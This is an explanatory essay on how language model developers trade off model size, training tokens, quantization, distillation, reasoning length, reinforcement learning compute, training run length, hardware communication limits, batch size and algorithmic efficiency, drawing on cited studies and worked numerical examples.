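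A model trained in 4 bits can run in 4 bits without further rounding. But rounding errors during training may affect over-trained models differently from compute-optimal ones. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) treats rounding in the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, as a loss of effective parameters, and rounding in the backward pass as a loss of effective training tokens.

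In a compute-optimal model, losing 10% of the effective parameters would raise the loss about as much as losing 10% of the effective tokens. Llama 3 8B is already limited mainly by its size. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, losing 10% of its effective parameters would raise its loss about five times as much as losing 10% of its effective tokens. A lab that over-trains a small model in low precision should therefore be most careful with the forward pass.

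### Train small, or train large and compress?

In 2023, the AI researcher Finbarr Timbers argued that anyone training a model for users should choose a smaller one and keep training it well after progress has slowed. Although quantization and distillation can make large models cheap to run, Timbers argued that labs should use both and still train for longer, because these techniques should work on models of every size.

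The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this answered the wrong question. Gwern argued that users want the best model that fits their inference budget, regardless of its size during training, and that this may be a compressed version of a much larger model. In Gwern's hypothetical example, a larger, compute-optimal model has a 10% lower loss than an over-trained one. If quantization raises its loss by 1–2%, that loss is still about 8% lower than the over-trained model's.

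Kumar and colleagues' results support part of Gwern's case. If over-trained models lose more when quantized, Timbers was wrong to assume that compression works equally well for every model. But the difference in loss between over-trained and compute-optimal models is small, which is less favourable to Gwern. At Chinchilla's budget, even a perfect model would have a loss only 8% below the compute-optimal model's. For the same training compute, a model a quarter of the optimal size has a loss only 1% higher. Rounding the optimal model from 16 bits to 4 would make it take up as much memory as the quarter-size model at 16 bits, but a 1–2% increase in loss would cancel its advantage.

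The gap is wider for more extreme over-training. By the corrected fit, a compute-optimal model with Llama 3 8B's training budget would have 81 billion parameters and a loss about 2.7% lower. It would have to shrink tenfold to fit in the same memory, but quantizing it from 16 bits to 4 would shrink it only fourfold. Quantization alone therefore isn't enough to prove Gwern right. Gwern's argument also covered distillation, which can shrink a model much further.

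### When distillation wins

In distillation, a larger "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the smaller "student" learns to match those probabilities. They contain more information than the actual next token alone, such as which other tokens were plausible.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher usually produced a better student, but if the teacher was too much better than the student, the student had trouble imitating it and ended up worse.

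Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if both of these conditions held:

- The student's training compute or number of tokens was below a threshold, which rises with the size of the student.
- The teacher already existed, or the lab had other uses for it.

The first condition matters most for heavily over-trained models. Distillation can save a lab some of the tokens it would need to over-train a model, but with enough text, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, even when the compute used for the teacher wasn't counted.

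The second condition concerns the teacher's compute. Busbridge and colleagues split the total into three parts, which under the usual 2N rule are:

total compute = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. The second term exceeds the first when the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

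The table applies this to a hypothetical student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 70 billion, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. These are the sizes of the two smaller Llama 3 models, but Meta did not report training them this way.

| What the lab has to pay for | Total compute (FLOP) | Relative to the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| Student, and running an existing teacher | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
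| Student, and training a teacher whose stored outputs serve many students | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 |
| Student, and both training and running the teacher | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 12.7 |

When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the budget, the best distilled student was always worse than a model of the same size that had used the whole budget for ordinary training. Timbers's advice is therefore better than training a large model to distil it, if a lab wants only one small model and has no teacher. If the lab is building a large model anyway, as frontier labs do, Gwern's approach can be better because the teacher requires no extra training.

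That comparison assumes the lab has enough text to use the whole budget on the small model. Kim and colleagues showed that when text is the limit, even a lab with no existing teacher can gain by training a large system first. The case for distillation should therefore get stronger if compute keeps growing faster than the supply of text.

Distillation also makes published figures for training compute misleading. A developer usually reports the student's parameters and tokens, and the 6ND estimate from those is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for every row of the table, although the real total varies almost thirteenfold. A distilled model can make it seem that a lab no longer needs a large training run, when the lab used one to train the teacher.

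## How do long reasoning and reinforcement learning change the best model size?

The computation needed to answer a query depends on both the model's size and the number of tokens it writes. Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some systems make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Both methods use extra computation on a single query, which is called test-time compute.

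Each extra parameter therefore adds more compute per answer as answers get longer. The half-size model in the earlier example breaks even with the 73-billion-parameter model after 2.1 trillion served tokens. That is 4.2 billion answers at 500 tokens each, but only 140 million at 15,000 tokens each.

Sardana and colleagues' method can account for longer answers by counting more inference tokens. But it assumes that the model answers each question once, so it cannot show how extra attempts improve the result.

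### Several attempts with a smaller model

For the same inference compute, a small model can make more attempts than a large one, but each attempt is less likely to succeed. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues looked for the best compromise. They chose the model's size, its training tokens and the number of attempts, k, together, under two limits:

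6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_train is the training budget, and C_inf is the compute allowed for each token of the answer, summed over all k attempts. The limits are separate, so a lab cannot use compute saved on inference for training, and the number of users does not matter.

They measured success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

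pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a large model solves a problem 40% of the time, and a model a quarter of its size solves it 20% of the time. The small model can make four attempts with the compute the large model uses for one, and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4) is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Even with a 12% success rate per attempt, it would still match the large model's 40%.

The advantage is smaller when problems vary in difficulty. The small model might solve half the problems 40% of the time and the other half never. It would still average 20% on a single attempt, but its average pass@4 would be only 44%, because extra attempts don't help on problems it can never solve.

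Roberts and colleagues modelled the effect of extra attempts in two ways. The first adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of minus the logarithm of pass@k, and G and γ are fitted constants. With a fixed inference limit, k equals C_inf/(2N), so a larger model gets fewer attempts and the last term grows. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, as in the original Chinchilla calculation, gives:

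αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The ordinary compute-optimal condition lacks the last term. Adding that term makes the parameter term larger at the optimum, so the best model has fewer parameters and trains on more tokens.

The second approach predicts accuracy directly. It models success rates across questions as a beta distribution with shape parameters a and b, which it estimates from the Chinchilla loss. It then averages pass@k over that distribution. With a = 1 and b = 4, for example, the average success rate is 20% on one attempt and 50% on four. The estimated optimal amount of over-training was even higher with this approach than with the first.

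### How well the prediction held up

Roberts and colleagues fitted both approaches to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 of the models from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained the other 21 to fill in the heavily over-trained range. The eight tasks were four existing tests of language and school science and four synthetic sets of 1,000 short questions on factual recall, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial relations.

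To check the method, they fitted it to only the 85 existing models and predicted the results of the new ones. The average error was 2.8% for the first approach and 8.4% for the second, and both somewhat overestimated performance. They also compared the best over-trained model with the best conventional one at the same training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and the same inference limit. The over-trained model did better on all eight tasks, four of which appear below.

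| Task | Best over-trained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Synthetic arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Synthetic spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The inference limit allowed the 37-million-parameter model about 27 attempts and the 901-million-parameter model only one. The 6ND rule implies that the small model trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter.

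The over-trained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, the best over-trained model scored 66.8% and the best conventional one 57.6% when the team fine-tuned on the answers alone. The recommended amount of over-training fell slightly after fine-tuning, which is consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that over-trained models are harder to fine-tune. The team did not test reinforcement learning.

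These results are good evidence about small models on simple tasks, but much weaker evidence about frontier models. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were easy by current standards, although the models still failed almost every ARC-Easy question. The inference limit also applies to compute per token, so it doesn't account for the fact that a small model may need longer answers.

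Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This is reasonable for programming problems with automatic tests, which can identify the attempt that works. If nobody can tell which attempt is right and the user picks one at random, the small model in the example above succeeds 20% of the time, half as often as the large one.

The forecasts for large training budgets also depend heavily on the inference limit. Roberts and colleagues set it at 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for these forecasts, which is enough for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, so any larger model would exceed it on the first attempt. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla fit recommends about 310 billion parameters, while a 70-billion-parameter model would train on about 340 tokens per parameter. The limit therefore forces considerable over-training at that scale, even if extra attempts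 bring no benefit.

### What happens in a reinforcement learning step

Long answers and repeated attempts also matter during training, because reinforcement learning relies on both. Each step has three parts:

1. The model generates several attempts at each of a set of problems.
2. An automatic checker or a second model scores the attempts.
3. The training software updates the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

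Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes about 6N. If the software trains on each attempt once and scoring takes almost no compute, the total is 8N per token, and generation accounts for a quarter of it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, measured a similar split in their best runs with simple rule-based scoring, where updates took about 72% of the operations. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring, that share fell to about 44%. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so the match with the 8N rule is partly a coincidence.

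In reinforcement learning, generation accounts for a much larger share of the time than of the operations. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits generation, just as it does when a model serves users. If updates ran at 30% of the chips' rated speed and generation at 5%, generation would take two thirds of the time.

In most measurements, generation takes up half or more of each step. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier figures of about 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. They measured 49% on ordinary problems and 58% on problems that needed longer reasoning. These figures are for systems that finish generating before they update the model.

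Other systems run generation and training on separate chips. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used 20 groups of chips for generation and 8 for training, and the training chips still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a 2026 announcement from the programming-tools company Cursor, reports that attempts by coding agents can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

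A model that needs less compute to generate text therefore also needs less compute to train with reinforcement learning. If generation takes 70% of each training step and a lab makes it twice as fast, the step takes 35% less time, and the lab can fit in about 54% more steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives this benefit to training as one reason for its attention design, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens. The paper describes ordinary attention as an obstacle to effective post-training as well as to serving long texts.

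Making the model smaller has a similar effect. Suppose the full-size and half-size models in the worked example need the same number of attempts, of the same length. The half-size model takes 1.26 times the pretraining compute but only half the compute for reinforcement learning. If r is the full-size model's reinforcement learning compute as a fraction of its pretraining compute, the half-size model is cheaper to train overall when:

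1.26 + 0.5r < 1 + r

This holds when r is above about 0.52. The smaller model then saves compute even before it serves any customers. For a model three quarters of the optimal size, which needs only 3% more pretraining, the threshold is about 0.12.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

Until about 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's shift towards post-training. Post-training's share of compute has since risen at some labs, but estimates differ widely. In the table, the first three rows are estimates by Epoch AI, the fourth comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, and the last comes from the marketing firm Digital Applied and is for an earlier Cursor model.

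| Model | Compute compared with pretraining | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | Reinforcement learning |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | All post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | All post-training |

The two lowest figures are poor guides to what a frontier lab needs. Microsoft and Nvidia first fine-tuned the models behind them on reasoning written by other models, so they benefited from reinforcement learning that someone else had already done. The Composer figure is second-hand, and Cursor started from an existing base model rather than planning pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

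The DeepSeek-R1 estimate is more informative. Epoch AI estimated that its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for 2 trillion generated tokens, which matches the rule of 8N FLOP per token for a model with 37 billion active parameters. With 20% as much compute as pretraining, reinforcement learning would favour a model slightly smaller than the compute-optimal size, but not as small as half that size. With Composer 1.5's share of compute, it would favour the half-size model.

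Reinforcement learning's share of training compute cannot keep rising as fast as it did at first. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as it had used for o1, its first reasoning model, four months earlier. Epoch AI took this figure to refer to reinforcement learning compute and argued that such growth must slow once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training budget. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

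Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to choose a model's size by its pretraining loss, because two models with equal loss can differ greatly by the end of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays OpenAI's internal measurements of GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

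Pretraining loss still seems to be a good guide to how well a model can do after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, then on reasoning traces, then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the models with lower pretraining loss almost always did better afterwards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that Cursor found an effect in the same direction in a much larger coding model.

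Shen and colleagues also used their fitted law to find the best way to divide a training budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Those shares correspond to r between 0.25 and 0.39, below the threshold for the half-size model. The best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the Chinchilla recommendation, so including reinforcement learning in the budget did not by itself justify heavy over-training.

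The best share may rise with the total budget at first and then fall, as it does in the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026). In that model, pretraining always gets the largest share.

### The case for a larger model

The calculation in favour of the half-size model assumes that both models need the same number of attempts. A larger model may solve problems in fewer attempts or with shorter reasoning, which would offset some or all of the extra compute it uses per token.

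On hard problems, a small difference in ability can greatly change how many attempts a model needs. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts needs seven to have an even chance of solving a problem, while one that succeeds on 1% needs 69. When success is rare, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is roughly k × p, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Halving the model's size and doubling its attempts therefore helps only if p falls by less than half, and extra attempts don't help at all if the smaller model can never solve the problem.

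A larger model can also be worth the extra compute in reinforcement learning. GRPO, a widely used method, compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns almost nothing. With eight attempts per problem, a larger model that succeeds on 10% of attempts gets at least one success in 57% of groups, while a smaller model that succeeds on 1% does so in only 8%. The larger model would get about seven times as many useful groups, enough to make up for needing up to seven times as much compute to run.

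Some evidence supports this view. Shen and colleagues found that, among models pretrained on the same number of tokens, larger ones improved slightly faster with reinforcement learning. But the number of pretraining tokens mattered more than size, which also supports training a small model for longer. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the success rate on a single attempt. In the larger models, though, it hardly changed the chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), and more pretraining often raised that chance more.

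An example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports the same conclusion. A reasoning model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute matched it by using 14 times as many tokens. If both models were compute-optimal, the smaller one would have had about a third of the parameters, so its answers would have taken more than four times as much compute. In another example, DeepSeek's V4-Flash still trailed V4-Pro on the hardest tasks even when it reasoned for longer.

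Large inference budgets may further strengthen the case for larger models. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any task in training. If larger models can do this better, customers with valuable problems would have a reason to pay for them, but Tillman distinguishes between kinds of test-time scaling, not between model sizes. Cursor's plans may also support the case for larger models. Although its training requires long attempts, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

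None of this evidence comes from a direct test at frontier scale. Wilhelm and Kao compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal reinforcement learning budgets and found that the best use of the budget depended on the model's size, the scoring method and the test. Small models have a clearer advantage when they are capable of the task and its answers are easy to check. On problems near the limit of what any model can do, a larger model may well use less compute per solution.

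### Is the cost of long reasoning here to stay?

A lab pays for training once but for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that most of the gains from reasoning models come from longer reasoning and so carry this recurring cost. Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that was probably its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the earlier model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from reinforcement learning when both models use the same number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

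| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier credited reinforcement learning with about half the gain. They measured its contribution with the model's hidden reasoning switched off, but Ord points out that the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor in that mode. Ord's own estimate rests on one pair of models and assumes a linear relationship between score and the logarithm of length, which cannot hold for scores near 0% or 100%.

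Ord has also argued that labs will find it hard to escape this cost through more reinforcement learning, because matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this figure comes from reading slopes off charts with few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO.

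The main objection is that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 each year, through smaller models, more concise reasoning, better inference software and cheaper chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to reach about the same score, at about a third of the total cost. If costs fell tenfold each year, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later.

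Epoch AI acknowledges that this pace may not last. Models may need some minimum size to be good at varied, multi-step work, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle in practice.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a model may use more tokens just because the task is larger. A project that would take a person a week needs more tokens than one that would take an hour. On this view, the cost is a burden only if it rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work.

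Epoch AI's reply is convincing about old capabilities, but a lab choosing the size of its next model has to serve the newest capabilities at their launch price. Smaller models are also one reason the cost falls. However, if the cost falls quickly, a cheaper model may replace the lab's new one sooner, and a model that serves fewer tokens in its lifetime is less likely to recover the cost of over-training.

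## How fast is training becoming more efficient, and what limits its speed?

The compute of a training run is the product of four factors:

compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips actually reach.

The table adds ranges and shares to Epoch AI's estimates of how fast each factor has grown for leading models since 2018. The shares leave out utilisation because few developers publish it.

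| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Utilisation | about 1.1× | – | – |

Nearly three quarters of the growth therefore came from extra spending on more chips and longer runs. Even perfect utilisation would only about double the chips' output. Chips also run faster when they calculate with fewer bits, but this could reduce the model's quality.

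For a lab with a fixed budget, operations per dollar matter more than speed per chip. Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.35-fold a year.

### How long a run should last

A lab could double its compute by training for twice as long, but to finish by the same date, it would have to start earlier, with worse chips and older methods. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out when the extra time stops being worth it.

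Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and wants to finish at time T. If the training that a dollar buys per day grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time S achieves:

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is what a dollar bought at the outset. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a training run depends only on g, the rate of progress.

Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to 1.35-fold a year for hardware improvement and about threefold a year for algorithms, so g is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or 1.40. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

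The longest training run worth doing depends heavily on the assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a limit of 3.6 years if only hardware improves, and 6.5 months if algorithms also improve and budgets grow. Growing budgets are a reason to wait only if a lab can't add new chips during a run, and Epoch AI now thinks labs can. In May 2026, it added a case to the original analysis in which budgets grow, algorithms improve and labs add chips during the run. The limit in that case was 10.2 months.

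The nine-month limit is also quite soft. With g at 1.40, a 12-month run achieves 94% as much as a run of the best length, an 18-month run 70%, and a three-month run 67%.

The main objection is that developers don't plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 student project with mentors from Epoch AI, tested the theory on data from 95 past runs. On average, developers used chips that had been on the market for 2.54 years, which roughly halved the speed they got per dollar. Longer runs also got more operations per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training longer. Researchers associated with the group EleutherAI said they gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware.

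The project also found two faults in the theory. First, new chips arrive every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing. Second, the formula counts the full price of the chips toward one model, even though the lab keeps them after the run.

These are good reasons to doubt the hardware part of the argument, but hardware progress matters less than algorithmic progress. Without any hardware progress, the best length for a training run rises only from 8.6 months to 10.9. The limit has also held up reasonably well as an upper bound. The longest run in the project's data lasted six months, which contradicted only the strictest version of the theory.

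Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length stopped growing and the other trends continued, training compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. To make up the difference, labs would have to increase the number of chips per run 2.6-fold each year.

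### Splitting a run across more chips

Using more chips is harder than training for longer, because the chips have to exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the first transformer took 8 chips and 12 hours to train, while Llama 3 405B took about 16,000 chips and two months. Labs divide the work in four ways:

- **Data parallelism:** each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups combine their results before each update to the parameters.
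- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange results after almost every one.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** each chip holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next chip.
- **Expert parallelism:** in a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts.

Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, for example, used 4,096 chips. They made 64 copies of the model and divided each into 8 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the multiplications in each stage.

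Each chip's share of the work shrinks as the number of chips grows, which can make training less efficient. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so if the matrices are small enough, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. On Nvidia's H100, this happens with 8-bit numbers when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. The connections between chips have a similar limit.

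*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimated that, with the technology of the time, these problems would start to reduce utilisation substantially in a three-month run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and would make a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible.

The lower threshold comes mainly from bandwidth, the amount of data that the connections can carry per second. A lab can still go past it by buying more chips and accepting lower utilisation. The upper one comes from latency, the delay before any data arrives, and extra chips do not help. It follows from a short calculation:

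1. Each layer has about two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the delay in the network.
2. With 120 layers, one update therefore takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.
3. Three months leave time for at most 1.8 billion updates.
4. If each update uses 4 million tokens, the model can train on at most 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
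5. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

Faster chips do not necessarily raise the lower threshold. The H100 does arithmetic faster than its predecessor, the A100, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the largest models it could train efficiently were smaller, because its memory and network had not improved as much as its arithmetic speed. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. They estimated that better connections might allow runs at most 100 times as large, and that larger runs would require changing the training method.

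No published run comes close to either threshold. The largest known run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would use nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth of the lower threshold.

### How large a batch can get

The most promising way to raise both thresholds is to use larger batches, with more tokens between updates. A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel, and the model needs fewer updates to train on the same text.

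But each update is an estimate of how the parameters should change, based on a sample of text. Once the sample is large enough for a good estimate, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work in which the progress per update is proportional to 1/(1 + B_crit/B). B is the batch size, and B_crit is the critical batch size, beyond which the returns fall quickly. To reach a given loss, a model then needs:

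updates = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min and D_min are the fewest updates and tokens that could reach that loss.

| Batch size relative to critical | Tokens relative to the minimum | Updates relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1× | 11× |
| Half | 1.5× | 3× |
| Equal | 2× | 2× |
| Double | 3× | 1.5× |
| Ten times | 11× | 1.1× |

Training with a larger batch takes fewer updates, which lowers the minimum training time, but it requires more tokens and therefore more compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that the largest batch a lab can manage may therefore be a poor choice.

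How far batches can grow depends on how B_crit changes with scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it depends on the loss, which falls slowly, so that B_crit grows only as the sixth root of training compute. Newer experiments are more encouraging. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes growth with the square root of the number of training tokens as the standard finding. *Power Lines* (2025) cites one such fit, from a model with 302 million parameters:

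B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

The same study found that model size made little difference if the number of tokens stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that if batches grow this quickly, utilisation would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 100 times the original threshold.

DeepSeek already uses much larger batches than the 4 million tokens in the latency calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro's batches started small and grew to 94.4 million tokens. Starting small makes sense because the critical batch size rises as the model improves. For 33 trillion training tokens, the formula above gives a critical batch size of about 52 million tokens, which DeepSeek apparently exceeded.

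That may have been less wasteful than the table suggests, because DeepSeek trained most of the parameters with Muon, a newer optimizer. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needs fewer tokens than Adam, the usual choice, and that this advantage does not shrink as batches grow. The formula also extrapolates very far from a small model.

V4-Pro's training took at least 350,000 updates. If it lasted three months, each update took about 22 seconds on average, thousands of times longer than the minimum that latency allows.

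### Why over-training needs more time

An over-trained model processes more tokens, so it needs more updates unless its batches grow too. It also has fewer parameters, so each matrix multiplication is smaller and leaves less work to divide among chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention both problems.

How serious they are depends on what determines the critical batch size. If it depends on the loss, a small model that matches a large one can use only the same batch size, so the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. If it depends on the number of tokens, the small model can use larger batches. The table applies both assumptions to the smaller versions of the 73-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

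| Size relative to the optimum | Training tokens | Updates, if critical batch depends on loss | Updates, if it grows as D^0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5× | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| One quarter | 18× | 18× | 4.6× |

Smaller models usually have fewer layers, so each update can be faster. In Hoffmann and colleagues' models, the number of layers grew roughly as N^0.27, which would give the half-size model 17% fewer layers and the quarter-size model 31% fewer. The resulting speedup would offset only a small part of the time added by the extra updates.

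Over-training also lowers the thresholds. With k tokens per parameter instead of 20, the parameter count N of the largest model that latency allows is proportional to 1/k. Training compute is 6kN², so it is also proportional to 1/k. At 200 tokens per parameter, the latency limit falls from 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula for utilisation has the same form, so the lower threshold would fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

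This would be close to the largest runs if labs still used batches of 4 million tokens, but both thresholds rise with the square of the batch size. DeepSeek's batches are about 24 times as large, which would raise the thresholds more than 500-fold for a dense model. For a model as sparse as V4-Pro, the formula gives an increase of only about 17-fold, because each expert processes a small part of the batch. That increase still more than offsets the effect of 200 tokens per parameter.

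For now, the main drawback of over-training a model is the extra compute it uses. The extra updates could become a problem for a very large run, or for a lab that wants to finish an over-trained model within weeks.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms avoid these limits because they reach the same loss with fewer operations. The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed over 200 results on two standard text datasets from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Models still improved more from growth in compute than from better algorithms.

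Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations each saved less than half of the compute. Together, the innovations and the switch from an LSTM to a transformer made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

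They could account for much more by assuming that some gains increase with scale. Extrapolated to a typical budget in 2023, of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate has three parts:

- The transformer, with its size chosen by Kaplan's law, was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.
- The change from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's added a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else they included added a factor of 2.6.

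Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

A rate of algorithmic progress means little without a reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all with the same design. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on a small difference between exponents.

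If this is right, progress in algorithms would slow down without growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the measurements but explains them differently, arguing that researchers developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With less compute, they might have found better methods for small models. The historical data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

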